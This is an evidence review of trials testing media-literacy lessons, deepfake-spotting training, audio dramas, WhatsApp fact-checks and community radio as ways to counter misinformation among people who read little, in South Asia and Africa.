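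A government course with a certificate carries more weight than a visit from a stranger. The English classes had the same agency, libraries and certificate, so official backing alone didn't produce the gains, but it may have made pupils take the lessons seriously. More than 95% of parents surveyed said they would enrol their children again, and over a quarter of those mentioned their trust in Jeevika. Differences between the teachers might also explain some of the gains, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and trained them differently.

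There is better evidence that the subject of the lessons matters. In Lahore, feedback raised scores by about 0.18 on stories about health, safety and food, but by only about 0.02 on political ones. In Gaya, political corrections backfired with one party's supporters. The Bihar teachers taught only about health, and their pupils then did better on politics as well. It may be easier to learn how to doubt a story when the examples don't threaten anyone's party. Testing this would require teaching the same lesson with health examples in some villages and political ones in others, which no one has done. Amar and colleagues saw no difference between supporters of different parties, but they had to estimate each family's party from what local leaders said about how its caste group voted. Such a rough measure could hide a real difference.

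Teachers in Bihar also tried to change what pupils considered acceptable to share, most directly in the role-play about relatives. Pupils became less willing to pass on a friend's false story. Because every treated village got the whole package, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the talk about norms and how much from knowing more about health.

Personal feedback is the only part of media-literacy teaching whose effect a trial has partly isolated. In Lahore both groups saw the same video, so the difference between them must come from what the interviewer did next, which was to tell people their scores and explain the clues. The trial can't separate the effects of those two steps. In Gaya, interviewers also explained why stories were false, but they didn't go over each person's mistakes. People may need to find out that they were fooled before they take the advice seriously.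 The Lahore trial gives this some support, because people who scored poorly at the start seemed to gain more from the feedback, though the difference could be chance.

Another objection is that most people already have the skill to spot false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people on average rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. It concludes that most people can spot false news when asked to, and that it may be more useful to work on their motivation. This fits the results from Gaya, where people rejected most of the false stories without any lesson, but fits poorly with those from rural Uttar Pradesh, where people believed 62% of false headlines and 72% of true ones. People who believe most headlines, true or false, need to learn which ones to doubt, and a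 reminder to be careful won't teach them that.

A planned study may help separate some of these explanations. Schoenberger reports in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that Badrinathan plans a follow-on study in Brazilian public schools to compare two ways of teaching media literacy. It should help show which works better, at least for pupils.

### Games and text messages

Games are a cheaper way to give people practice. Most of them use inoculation, and their results in India are poor. *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* (Harjani, Basol and colleagues, 2023) tested an adapted version of a common inoculation game and found no evidence that it worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that Bad News, the best-known of these games, helped players tell true Indian headlines from false ones.

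Literacy might be part of the reason the game that Harjani and colleagues tested failed. *Adopt a cultural-historical perspective to adapt misinformation interventions* (Panizza and colleagues, 2025) suggests that games designed in highly literate cultures may not suit cultures where fewer people read. This is a reasonable guess, not a finding, and testing it would require comparing readers and non-readers playing the same game.

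A study in Indonesia had a more hopeful result. In *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information*, Facciani, Apriliawati and Weninger (2024) built a game that looks like a WhatsApp chat and tested it with 1,006 people. Players became more sceptical of false headlines and less inclined to share them, without becoming more suspicious of true ones. This may be because the game was made for Indonesians and looked like an app they already used. But it consists largely of written messages, which may limit its use for people who read poorly.

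Text-message courses have the same limitation. In Kenya, researchers texted English-speaking Facebook users a short lesson each day for five days, which cut the number of false posts they said they would share by 28% on average compared with no course. A version about how posts play on people's emotions worked better than one about faulty reasoning. *Battling Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users Africa* reports that a single set of tips on Facebook Messenger in Kenya and Nigeria reduced intended sharing of false COVID-19 posts by 7.5%. Both figures are relative reductions in intended sharing, and all participants could read well enough to use Facebook.

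A five-day course could be delivered as voice notes or recorded calls. The lesson about emotions would probably still work in that form, since people can hear when a message is trying to frighten them, but the Kenyan result doesn't show that a spoken version would work. Tips that interviewers read aloud to villagers in Uttar Pradesh failed, which is a reason for caution, although the villagers heard them only once.

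### Adults who have left school

None of these trials gave a course to adults who had never learned to read. The closest evidence comes from the parents in Bihar. The typical mother had one to five years of schooling and the typical father six to nine, so many of these parents probably read with difficulty, and some probably could not read at all. The parents improved by 0.27 on health stories, almost as much as their children.

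The parents may have learned facts rather than a way of judging stories. Amar and colleagues could establish a gain for parents only on health, the subject their children had studied. A mother who learns from her daughter that exorcism won't cure a snake bite has learned something useful, but it won't help her with a faked video of a politician.

Research on teaching adults directly is thin. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review of community health-literacy programmes that could include only seven studies out of 1,117 articles. Reviewers of school programmes for teenagers also found benefits, but these were generally short-term. The Bihar results are unusual in lasting four months. Schoenberger says one problem the course leaves unsolved is how to teach adults who have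 left school.

Much of the Bihar course could carry over to a class of adults who can't read. Discussion, role-play, asking a health worker about a cure and waiting before forwarding a message don't require reading. The class would have to drop the summary sheets, image searches and fact-checking websites, or have someone else do the reading. It should also give each person feedback on stories they have just judged, as in Lahore. This design draws on several trials, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

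The same lessons would help only partly against synthetic media. Asking who made a recording, and why, works the same way for an AI-made clip as for an old photograph with a false caption. In Lahore, people who got feedback were more likely to mention a problem with the source when they explained why they thought a story was false. But the video there also taught people to look for poor quality and visible alterations, which may lead them to trust a clean deepfake more. Recognising deepfakes is a separate skill, and none of these courses tried to teach it. Asking about the source is also little help when a voice clone imitates a relative.

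Cost per learner is available only for the Bihar course. Amar and colleagues put it at about $4.84 per pupil in total, and estimate less than $1 if existing schoolteachers give the lessons and the cost of writing the curriculum is left out. A government would want the cheaper version, but they didn't test it. They avoided using public school teachers because many were overworked and often absent, and they warn that the course might not do as well in ordinary schools.

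Teaching teenagers may still be the cheapest way to reach parents who can't read, but it misses some of them. In Bihar, 42% of children leave school before tenth grade, and the course took only pupils in grades 8 to 12 whose families had said they were interested. The course would not reach homes where the children left school early, which probably also have the fewest readers.

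## Can people be taught to spot a deepfake?

Short lessons can help people pick out AI-made pictures, but nearly all the evidence comes from adults who read well. The gains often fade, or depend on which program made the fake. Researchers know much less about whether lessons help people recognise cloned voices, which are a greater danger to anyone who relies on voice notes.

### The Lahore trial

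The most direct test planned for people with weak digital skills seems to have no published results. Ali, Qazi and Raza (2023), in *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations*, registered a trial of 2,800 people in Lahore, to run from September 2023 to February 2024. Ali and Qazi had run the earlier Lahore trial of a video lesson.

The study plan had four treatments. An accuracy nudge would tell people that it matters whether a claim is accurate, and that deepfakes exist. A second treatment would give people tips for spotting false news, including deepfakes. Inoculation would show people several types of misinformation and explain the strategies its creators use. The last treatment would teach people to use a fact-checking service.

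The researchers split the trial into two stages so that no participant would leave believing a false story about a politician. In the first stage, they would compare people who got the nudge with people who didn't. After everyone had judged the stories, the researchers would reveal which were true and give the nudge to those who hadn't received it. The second stage would test the other three treatments on people who had already had the nudge and heard the answers, so it could measure only what each treatment adds. If hearing the answers is itself a good lesson, these three treatments will look weaker than they are.

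The registry entry, last updated in January 2024, lists the trial as ongoing. Until results appear, the trial provides no evidence for any of the four treatments. Its participants were chosen for weak digital skills and may read fairly well, so the results may not apply to people with low literacy.

LUMS's *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with low digital literacy judged true and false news, all presented as audio deepfakes. The researchers varied the story and the public figure. A second experiment tested awareness messages spread by influential people in the community. The description gives no results for either experiment. Because even the true stories came in a fake voice, the first experiment measures whether people believe the news, and someone could do well on it without noticing that the voice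 was cloned.

Two related projects do not yet answer the question either. Ali and Qazi's *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation* (2025) is a registered 250-person test of a ten-minute AI-made podcast. The podcast teaches listeners to think about sources and emotional appeals and requires no reading, but the registry entry lists no results. For *Deepfake Defense*, Munir, Sajjad and colleagues built a collection of fake Urdu speech for testing detection software.

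### Five lessons on AI pictures

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 Americans recruited online. All participants then judged whether 15 pictures, ten of them AI-made, were real.

One group read five tips, such as looking for extra fingers or shadows that don't fit. Another read the same tips, each beside a fake picture that showed the error. A third played a game in which they clicked on the error before time ran out. A fourth practiced by judging ten pictures and learned after each one only whether they were right. The last group read a paragraph on how AI makes images. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 600 more people.

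The table gives each lesson's gains over no lesson, in percentage points. The discernment figures come from the groups' average scores.

| Lesson | Fakes spotted, first run | Discernment, first run | Fakes spotted, repeat | Discernment, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tips | +7.5 | +6.5 | +11.3 | +5.6 |
| Tips with pictures | +13.0 | +9.0 | +12.6 | +12.4 |
| Game | +4.4 | +1.8 | +9.2 | +0.7 |
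| Practice | −1.3 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +2.4 |
| How AI makes images | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 | +0.2 |

Tips with pictures did best in both runs. The game seemed to help in the repeat, but its players also rejected 8.5 more real pictures in every 100, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Two weeks after the first run, no group was reliably ahead of the people who had no lesson. In the repeat, the group that got tips with pictures was still reliably ahead, by almost nine points.

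None of these lessons was designed for people who can't read, and 86% of the participants had gone to college. Practice comes closest to suiting non-readers, since it needs little more than a picture, two buttons and a signal for right or wrong, but it didn't work. The picture lesson worked, but it came with written tips and a written sentence pointing out each error. A teacher could say these aloud while pointing at errors such as fused fingers. That is probably the best format to try with non-readers, without the advice to look for garbled text and logos.

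Practice did not help, even though feedback was what helped in the earlier Lahore trial. But the Lahore interviewers explained the giveaways in each story, while the American participants heard only whether they were right. Geissler and colleagues also suspect that ten pictures were too few to learn from.

### How the flaws change

Such tips work only while fakes contain the errors the tips describe. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, inspected 100 faces from each of five image generators and recorded the errors. Three of the five generators show how much the errors can differ.

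| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd teeth | 1–20% of faces | None | None |
| Glasses that differ left and right | Over 50% of those with glasses | None | None |
| Earrings that don't match | Over 50% of those with earrings | 20–50% | None |
| Face looks too perfect | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Someone taught to check teeth and glasses would find nothing wrong with the GPT-5 faces and might trust them more as a result.

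The same researchers then trained 524 English-speaking adults with short videos and practice questions that explained each answer. Some got a general lesson on all five generators, and others got a lesson on the one generator they would be tested on. On single GPT-5 pictures, the general lesson left accuracy at about 75%, while the specific one raised it from 82% to 94%. With Stable Diffusion, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%. Specific lessons are therefore better, but a villager looking at a forwarded picture doesn't know which program made it.

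Accuracy had not fallen significantly five months later among the 342 people who returned, which is a more hopeful result than the American one. But the trial had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking the test repeatedly.

Newer fakes are not always harder to spot. Before any training, Guo and colleagues' participants did better on GPT-5 faces than on those from StyleGAN2, probably because their airbrushed look is easy to notice. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 volunteers judged portraits correctly 85% of the time. The fakes were made with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Phone users did slightly worse than computer users, and their accuracy fell faster with age, by about six points per decade. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), by contrast, people scored barely above chance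 on portraits and improved little over repeated sessions.

Results differ this much partly because researchers choose different pictures. Guo and colleagues' untrained participants picked the real face from a pair 67% of the time when the other came from the generator StyleGAN3. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used the same generator, but ordinary British adults scored only 42%. The researchers had left out faces with glasses, where errors are common. A fraudster can also avoid visible errors by making 50 pictures and sending the best one.

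Gray and colleagues' five-minute lesson raised the share of fake faces that ordinary people caught from 31% to 51%. Their ability to tell fake faces from real ones rose only to chance. It had been below chance before the lesson because they tended to judge the fake faces more real than the real ones.

### Current video and voices

Video is harder to judge than portraits. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and 62.5% of their answers were correct. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers recognised 60% of fake crisis videos and 72% of real ones. The type of fake also matters for video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers caught 79% of AI clips animated from a still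 image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. Xue's and Sarfraz's teams played their clips without sound, so neither study shows how well people who mainly listen would do.

Studies of voices are less encouraging. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners mistook clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time and could tell whether a voice was AI-made only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software increasingly imitates.

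Voice clones still have audible flaws. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), listeners heard a real recording and a clone, and mistook the best system's clone for the real one 35.6% of the time. A perfect clone would have fooled them 50% of the time. Listeners recognized the clones by their missing background sound and flatter pace and emotion, clues that a person who can't read could learn to hear. But a mother who gets a call in her daughter's cloned voice has no genuine recording of the same words to compare it with.

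Knowing the speaker doesn't seem to help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who heard a cloned voice of a professor they knew identified it as fake only 37% of the time. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that viewers got 23% right on high-quality deepfake videos of familiar people, and attributes this partly to overconfidence. A relative's voice is more familiar than a celebrity's face, so the comparison is loose. Even so, a lesson shouldn't assure parents that they would recognise a fake of their own child.

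In one study from the same review of voice studies, training sessions improved detection, so listening lessons may be worth testing. An education in computing made no difference to detection.

### Doubting genuine recordings

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real pictures, but their tests were too imprecise to show this. In the first run, people accepted 80% of real pictures after the picture lesson and 84% with no lesson. That gap could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as nine points. There was almost no gap in the repeat.

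It matters which run is right because most pictures people see are genuine. Suppose five of every 100 pictures a person sees are AI-made. On the first run's figures, the picture lesson would help them catch less than one extra fake but lead them to wrongly reject about four more genuine pictures. On the repeat's figures, they would wrongly reject almost no additional genuine pictures.

Other trials have found that training can make people doubt real images. Guo and colleagues' general lesson lowered accuracy on real photographs for three of the five generators, while the specific lessons did not. In the study by Gray and colleagues, trained people were less inclined to call any face real. Some of that shift was an improvement, since untrained people had been too inclined to call faces real. Training also made people better at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

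Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) found in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* that inoculation made political deepfakes less credible. This finding does not show whether inoculation made people distrust all video.

Poor connections probably make the problem worse. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that ordinary distortions lower a video's credibility, as deepfake flaws do. The Indian villagers who blamed blurred frames on the network were often right, and teaching them to suspect blur would make them distrust genuine clips. Sarfraz and colleagues' untrained viewers already mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Adding to such doubts would also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings.

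Lessons might also make people too sure of themselves. Xue and colleagues found that people who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the videos. Those who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident. These correlations don't prove that lessons would cause overconfidence, but trials should measure confidence and sharing as well as accuracy.

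### Teaching a routine instead

Official advice still tends to focus on appearances. Pakistan's telecoms regulator launched a campaign called "Spotting a Deepfake" in October 2025, according to CW Pakistan's *PTA Shares Key Tips To Identify Deepfakes And Stay Cyber Safe* (2025). *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues instead that people can no longer rely on their eyes and ears to detect forgeries.

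If that is right, it makes more sense to teach a fixed routine for messages that ask for money or report something alarming. Such a routine doesn't get harder to follow as voice clones improve. For example, a mother who gets a call from a strange number, supposedly from her son in jail, can hang up and call his usual number. A family can agree on a code word in advance and ask for it. Someone who receives a clip of a politician can ask the person who forwarded it where it came from.

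A routine also damages trust less. A mother who calls back doesn't have to decide whether the voice sounded odd, and if her son really is in trouble, he will answer or give the agreed word. Calling back takes a few minutes, which could matter in an emergency, but it doesn't teach her to disbelieve real calls.

Routines can also fail. Scammers can say that the son's phone is broken, and calling him may be too expensive if he works abroad. People forget code words, or give them away when a frightened voice begs them to hurry. Asking who sent a clip is little use if the answer is a cousin who got it from another group. The experiments described above didn't compare routines with lessons on flaws, so the case for routines rests on reasoning. The Lahore treatment on using a fact-checking service comes closest to teaching a routine, but such a service is better suited to public claims than to a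 call that seems to come from a relative.

For people who read little, a sensible lesson would start by teaching the routine and having them rehearse it aloud with someone playing a scammer who claims to have lost his phone. Examples of fakes could follow, to show how convincing they are, mixed with genuine recordings so that pupils also practise believing what is real. Sohail and colleagues worked with low-paid Pakistani adults to design support against misinformation, and the resulting design combined on-demand help with skills taught gradually. On-demand help matters most when the routine can't settle whether a recording is real, as with a minister's voice in a group chat, where there is nobody to call back.

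## Do spoken corrections and community radio change what people believe?

A villager can't check with a minister whether a voice recording in a group chat is real. A journalist or health official often can, but then has to get the answer to people who won't read it. Spoken corrections work to some extent. In randomised trials in Sierra Leone, Ghana, India and Burkina Faso, people heard someone reject a false health belief aloud and explain why. Afterwards, fewer of them held the belief, or they held it less firmly. The beliefs were old rumours that many people in the area already knew. Researchers did not ask participants to judge synthetic media in any of these trials, or in a fifth from South Africa that compared spoken with written fact-checks.

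### Naming the falsehood or telling only the truth

People usually catch typhoid from contaminated food and water, but many people in Freetown, Sierra Leone, believe that mosquitoes cause it or that it always comes with malaria. This confusion does harm because clinics often diagnose "typhoid-malaria" without a test and prescribe antibiotics that the patient may not need.

Specialists disagree about how to correct a false belief. Some would state only the facts, because they worry that repeating a falsehood makes it familiar, and familiar claims tend to seem true. Others think people give up a wrong explanation more easily if someone tells them why it is wrong and offers a better one.

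*Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* (Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2021) compared two audio dramas among 736 adults in Freetown in late 2019. The Freetong Players, a well-known theatre company, recorded both in Krio, the language most people there share. Each had four episodes of two to five minutes. In one, the characters discussed the false beliefs, and doctors and nurses explained what was wrong with them. In the other, doctors and nurses gave the correct information and nobody mentioned the false beliefs. A third group received two short messages about breastfeeding.

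At the start, 51% of participants blamed mosquitoes for typhoid and 59% thought the two diseases always occurred together. Interviewers returned about eight weeks later. The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of a belief are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't, so a ratio of 0.5 means the odds were half those in the breastfeeding group.

| Belief | Drama that named the falsehood | Drama with facts only |
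|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes cause typhoid | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Typhoid always comes with malaria | 0.32 | 0.49 |

If half of the breastfeeding group still blamed mosquitoes, the ratios in the first row would put the figure at about 24% for people who heard the naming drama and about 33% for those who heard only the facts.

Both dramas worked, and the one that named the falsehood seems to have worked better. The gap between the two dramas is less certain than the gap between either drama and nothing. In the raw figures, the gap between the dramas fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold, but it passed once they adjusted for schooling, income, religion, age and sex. More people in the facts-only group had studied beyond secondary school (40% against 33%), which may have made that drama look more effective in the raw figures.

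Naming the falsehood might help because someone who learns that typhoid comes from dirty water can still believe that it also comes from mosquitoes. But the drama that named the falsehood had more conflict, which Winters and colleagues suggest may have made it more memorable. They also point out that it spent extra time on the false beliefs, so a longer facts-only drama might have done better.

Naming the falsehood made little difference to what people learned about protecting themselves. When asked how to prevent typhoid, 67% of those who heard the drama that named the falsehood and 66% of those who heard only facts gave mostly correct answers, compared with 51% of the breastfeeding group. Both typhoid groups were also more likely than the breastfeeding group to say that they drank treated water to avoid typhoid. A health worker who mainly wants people to boil their water could reasonably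 leave out the false claim about mosquitoes.

The researchers found no sign that the naming drama spread the false beliefs. Among people who had the facts right at the start, those who heard it were less likely to be wrong eight weeks later than those who heard about breastfeeding. However, 94% of all participants had already heard of typhoid-malaria, so the drama could have introduced the idea to only a few of them. If a faked voice note has reached one village but not the next, denouncing it on the radio would bring it to people who had never heard it, and the Freetown result doesn't rule out that some of them would believe it.

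Few of the participants probably had trouble reading, since only 6% had no formal schooling and nearly nine in ten had at least some secondary education. Everyone needed a phone with WhatsApp, and the researchers gave people about a dollar's worth of mobile data for each message. Even so, 30% heard no episode. The results in the table include those people, so the dramas probably had a larger effect on those who listened. But the analysis left out anyone who answered "don't know" in either survey, so it would miss someone whom the drama moved from certainty to doubt. Those exclusions, together with the people interviewers couldn't find again, removed 153 of the 736 participants from the mosquito question.

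The researchers also tested the dramas with 60 people who had a mobile phone but not WhatsApp, to see whether the dramas would work without the app. That sample is too small to settle the question, because even two equal groups of 30 would reliably reveal only a difference of at least about 35 percentage points.

### A drama by phone call

A trial in Ghana came closer to what people who can't read could use, because it was done entirely by voice. In *Debunking COVID-19 vaccine misinformation with an audio drama in Ghana*, Winters, Christie and colleagues tested a three-and-a-half-minute drama against the rumour that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. UNICEF produced it with Ghana's health service, local fact-checkers and others. In the drama, a young couple who want children take their worry to their religious leader, who tells them that he and his wife have had a baby since they were vaccinated.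 A doctor then reassures them too, and they decide to get the vaccine.

An automatic system phoned 13,000 people who had all used a UNICEF phone service for young people. Half were assigned to hear the drama and half to hear a talk about child nutrition. The system played recorded questions in English or Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language, and people answered on their keypads. Only 2,087 people picked up and 991 finished the survey, and 658 of those finished a second one a month later.

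| Share who did not believe the rumour at all | Drama | Nutrition talk |
|---|---|---|
| Before listening | 46% | 48% |
| Straight after | 69% | 48% |
| A month later | 58% | 50% |

The gap shrank from 21 points to eight. The first figure is probably too high, because people gave that answer minutes after hearing a doctor give it in the same phone call. The eight-point gap is a better guide to the drama's effect. After a month, people who had heard the drama were also more likely to call the vaccines safe (69%, compared with 59% of those who had not).

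The trial didn't detect any effect of the drama on unvaccinated people's willingness to get the vaccine, but only 114 of them answered that question, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. A small rise in general trust in vaccines was no longer detectable after a month.

About 13% of those who finished the first call had no formal schooling and another 31% had only been to primary school. That is a far larger share than in Freetown, but Winters and colleagues don't report whether the drama worked as well for them. Straight after the call, people with primary schooling were more likely to believe the rumour than people with none, so the least schooled are not necessarily the most credulous.

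The main weakness of this method is low response. The system called 6,500 people to play them the drama, and 508 finished the survey. An eight-point gain among them comes to about 40 people, not counting any who listened and then hung up. The respondents had also once chosen to use a health information line, and they got a small payment in mobile data. A cold call to farmers who had never heard of the service would probably do worse.

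### Women learning to read a bus number

The trial whose participants best match low-literacy populations took place in Delhi. Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, recruited 434 women from a poor district through centres that teach women basic skills such as dialling a phone number or reading the number on a bus. More than two-fifths could not use a phone without help. Interviewers asked all the questions aloud and in private.

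All the women believed at least one of five common rumours about women's health. Most of them watched a 12-minute video in Hindi, usually in a group at the centre. The video covered ten false beliefs, such as that vaccines make girls infertile or that childlessness is a curse. For each, the presenter repeated the belief as a neighbour might put it, rejected it, and explained what was true and where to get care. The naming drama in Freetown used the same method.

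The researchers made the presenter with AI, and she introduced herself as an artificial health assistant. Some women saw a presenter who looked like a local health worker, and others saw a Western-looking one called Amy. Both presenters used the same script.

The researchers scored beliefs from −1, for complete agreement with the falsehoods, to +1, for complete rejection. On five questions asked before and after the video, women who saw the local-looking presenter gained 0.12 and those who saw Amy gained 0.06. A gain of 0.1 is equivalent to moving one step on a five-step answer scale on one of the five questions. The gains lasted for the three weeks of the study.

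Rani and colleagues report a much bigger effect, a 30% reduction in false belief with the local-looking presenter. They compared women who had watched the video with 84 women who hadn't, and expressed the difference as a share of the distance left to complete rejection. But the women who saw the local-looking presenter were closer to complete rejection before the video, at 0.20 against 0.04 for the comparison group. More than half of the final difference already existed then. Measured from their own starting point, these women covered about 15% of the distance.

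It is also unclear how much they learned beyond the questions they had just answered. On differently worded questions asked only after the video, those who saw the local-looking presenter scored 0.12 higher than the women who saw no video, but they had already led by at least that much on the earlier questions. The evidence for a gain on the repeated questions is stronger, although some of that gain may come from hearing the same question twice within an hour, with the answer in between.

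Women who read little or nothing can therefore take in a spoken correction and remember it for some weeks, but the change was small. Someone gathered them in a room and played the video, so the trial can't show whether they would have watched 12 minutes of it alone.

With AI, a health service could produce the same correction with many faces and in many languages without filming anyone. The presenter said aloud that she was artificial, so the women didn't have to read a notice. But a woman who gets used to good advice from an AI-made health worker may find it harder to doubt one selling a false cure for infertility.

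### Short texts and long podcasts

In a much longer trial in South Africa, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, mostly of false stories then circulating on social media. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* describes four formats. About 780 people were to get a one-sentence summary of each fact-check with a link to the full article. Three groups of roughly 1,500 people were each to get a different version of a podcast in which two hosts discussed the claims. The standard version lasted six to eight minutes, and a shorter one lasted four to six. In the third version, the hosts also said they understood how fear for one's family can lead a person to believe such things. A comparison group got no fact-checks.

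At the end of the study, the researchers asked people to judge true and false stories that Africa Check had not covered. The table shows each format's effect in standard deviations.

| Format | Telling true from false | Rejecting conspiracy theories | Trust in social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence texts | +0.12 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| Short podcast | None detected | None detected | None detected |
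| Standard podcast | None detected | +0.11 | −0.07 |
| Podcast with empathy | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.15 |

The texts did as well as or better than the two plain podcasts, and only the empathetic podcast matched them. The texts were also the only format that made people more willing to follow COVID-19 precautions. The people who improved did so mainly by doubting false stories, and they did not generally believe true ones less.

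The trial doesn't show that recording corrections is a waste of money where many people can't read, because it included hardly any such people. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and everyone had to understand English and answer a survey in a WhatsApp chat. J-PAL describes the participants as roughly representative of South Africans in education and other characteristics, but 89% reported secondary schooling and about three-quarters lived in towns or cities. They could read a sentence of text in a few seconds, while a person who can't read has to go and find someone to read it to them.

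The comparison also can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of length, because the texts were both written and very short. Nobody received a fact-check as a one-sentence voice note, which would bring the advantage of the texts to people who only listen. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the empathetic podcast was the longest format and did very well, while the shortened podcast, from which the producers had cut some of the talk about how they checked each claim, did worst. For people who don't read, the next comparison would be between a short spoken verdict and a longer, warmer explanation by the same voice.

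Money mattered more than format in getting people to listen closely to the fact-checks. The results in the table come from most of the participants, who took monthly quizzes on the fact-checks and earned more if they did well. The others got the same fact-checks but took quizzes about popular culture. They listened less closely and hardly improved at telling true stories from false ones. A fact-checking service can't pay its whole audience to listen, so it needs another way to hold their interest, which is the main reason producers turn to drama and radio.

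### Radio in Burkina Faso

Radio can reach women who have no phone to receive corrective voice notes. The best evidence on radio and false beliefs comes from rural Burkina Faso, where 66% of households have a radio but only 7% watch television at least once a week. *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) studied 7,515 women in 252 villages. Only 20% had ever been to school, and most almost certainly could not read.

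The researchers chose eight of 16 community radio stations by lottery to run a family planning campaign from June 2016 to December 2018. The other eight kept their usual programmes. Development Media International, a charity that runs health campaigns, wrote 90-second spots in local languages, which the stations played ten times a day, and ran three hour-long phone-in shows a week. Many women feared that contraceptives would make them sterile, so an actor playing "Commandant Zabra" regularly phoned in to repeat such rumours, and the discussion then rebutted them.

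At the end of the campaign, 17% of women in the areas it covered believed that modern contraceptives cause sterility, against 26% elsewhere, and 30% believed that they cause sickness, against 38%. Contraceptive use was about five percentage points higher, up from 29.5%. Women may tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear, but health ministry records also show that clinics in the campaign areas handed out 11% more injectable contraceptives. The campaign didn't change how many children women wanted or their views on gender roles, so Glennerster and colleagues think it worked by correcting mistaken beliefs about contraceptives.

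The researchers also gave solar-powered radios to randomly chosen women who had none at home. Where stations kept their usual programmes, women who got a radio were no less likely to believe the sterility rumour, and contraceptive use among them was 4.6 percentage points lower than among women who didn't get one. The researchers' best guess is that listening pressured women to behave like their neighbours, most of whom didn't use contraceptives. Call-in shows and debates took up 17% of peak listening time on these stations. Station managers said that callers often condemned family planning and that hosts felt unprepared to contradict them.

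That guess remains untested, because nobody compared stations with and without call-in shows. But listeners heard rumours on both kinds of phone-in, and only the campaign's shows always had someone ready to answer them. A station that invites callers to share what they have heard, without a nurse or fact-checker in the studio, may do more harm than good.

The campaign raised contraceptive use most among women who were already better informed or who had used contraceptives before. Radio may therefore help the least informed people least, even when they can understand it. The trial also can't separate the effect of the rebuttals from that of the rest of the campaign, including the amount of broadcasting and the larger number of women on air. One of the three researchers works for the charity that ran the campaign, though she didn't handle or analyse the data.

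Such a campaign is cheap. The pilot cost $3.1 million over two and a half years and covered about 5 million people, or roughly 25 cents per person a year. If the nine-point difference in the sterility belief held for all 625,000 women of childbearing age in range, the campaign cost about $55 for each woman it kept from holding the belief. On the same assumption, the nationwide version that followed in 2019 would cost about $10 per woman.

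Older radio research in the country measured health rather than beliefs. *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) studied an earlier campaign by the same charity. According to Glennerster and colleagues, the campaign had no detectable effect on child deaths, although clinic records suggested that more families sought care. *Behavior Change After 20 Months of a Radio Campaign* concludes that radio alone can change some health behaviours, but its evidence was largely mothers' own reports. Changing a belief is easier than changing the decisions that follow from it, as in Ghana, where people's opinion of the vaccine improved but their willingness to have it did not.

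All of these campaigns dealt with health, and no trial here tested radio on party politics. On that subject, the home lesson in Gaya backfired with one party's supporters.

### How a station checks a rumour

*From rumours to facts*, by the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, describes how Simli Radio, in the village of Dalun in northern Ghana, handles rumours. Listeners report them by phoning the station or calling in during programmes. Journalists then ask people who should know, such as the health service, chiefs, government officials or local organisations, and use reverse image search for pictures. They broadcast the answer in Dagbani and other local languages. According to the station manager, Abukari Abdul-Rahaman, presenters explain why the claim is false, how they checked it and what to rely on instead.

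In 2020, for example, people in the district heard that COVID-19 had broken out in nearby villages. The station asked the health service and local authorities, found that nobody had recorded any such outbreak, and said so in its news bulletins and discussion programmes.

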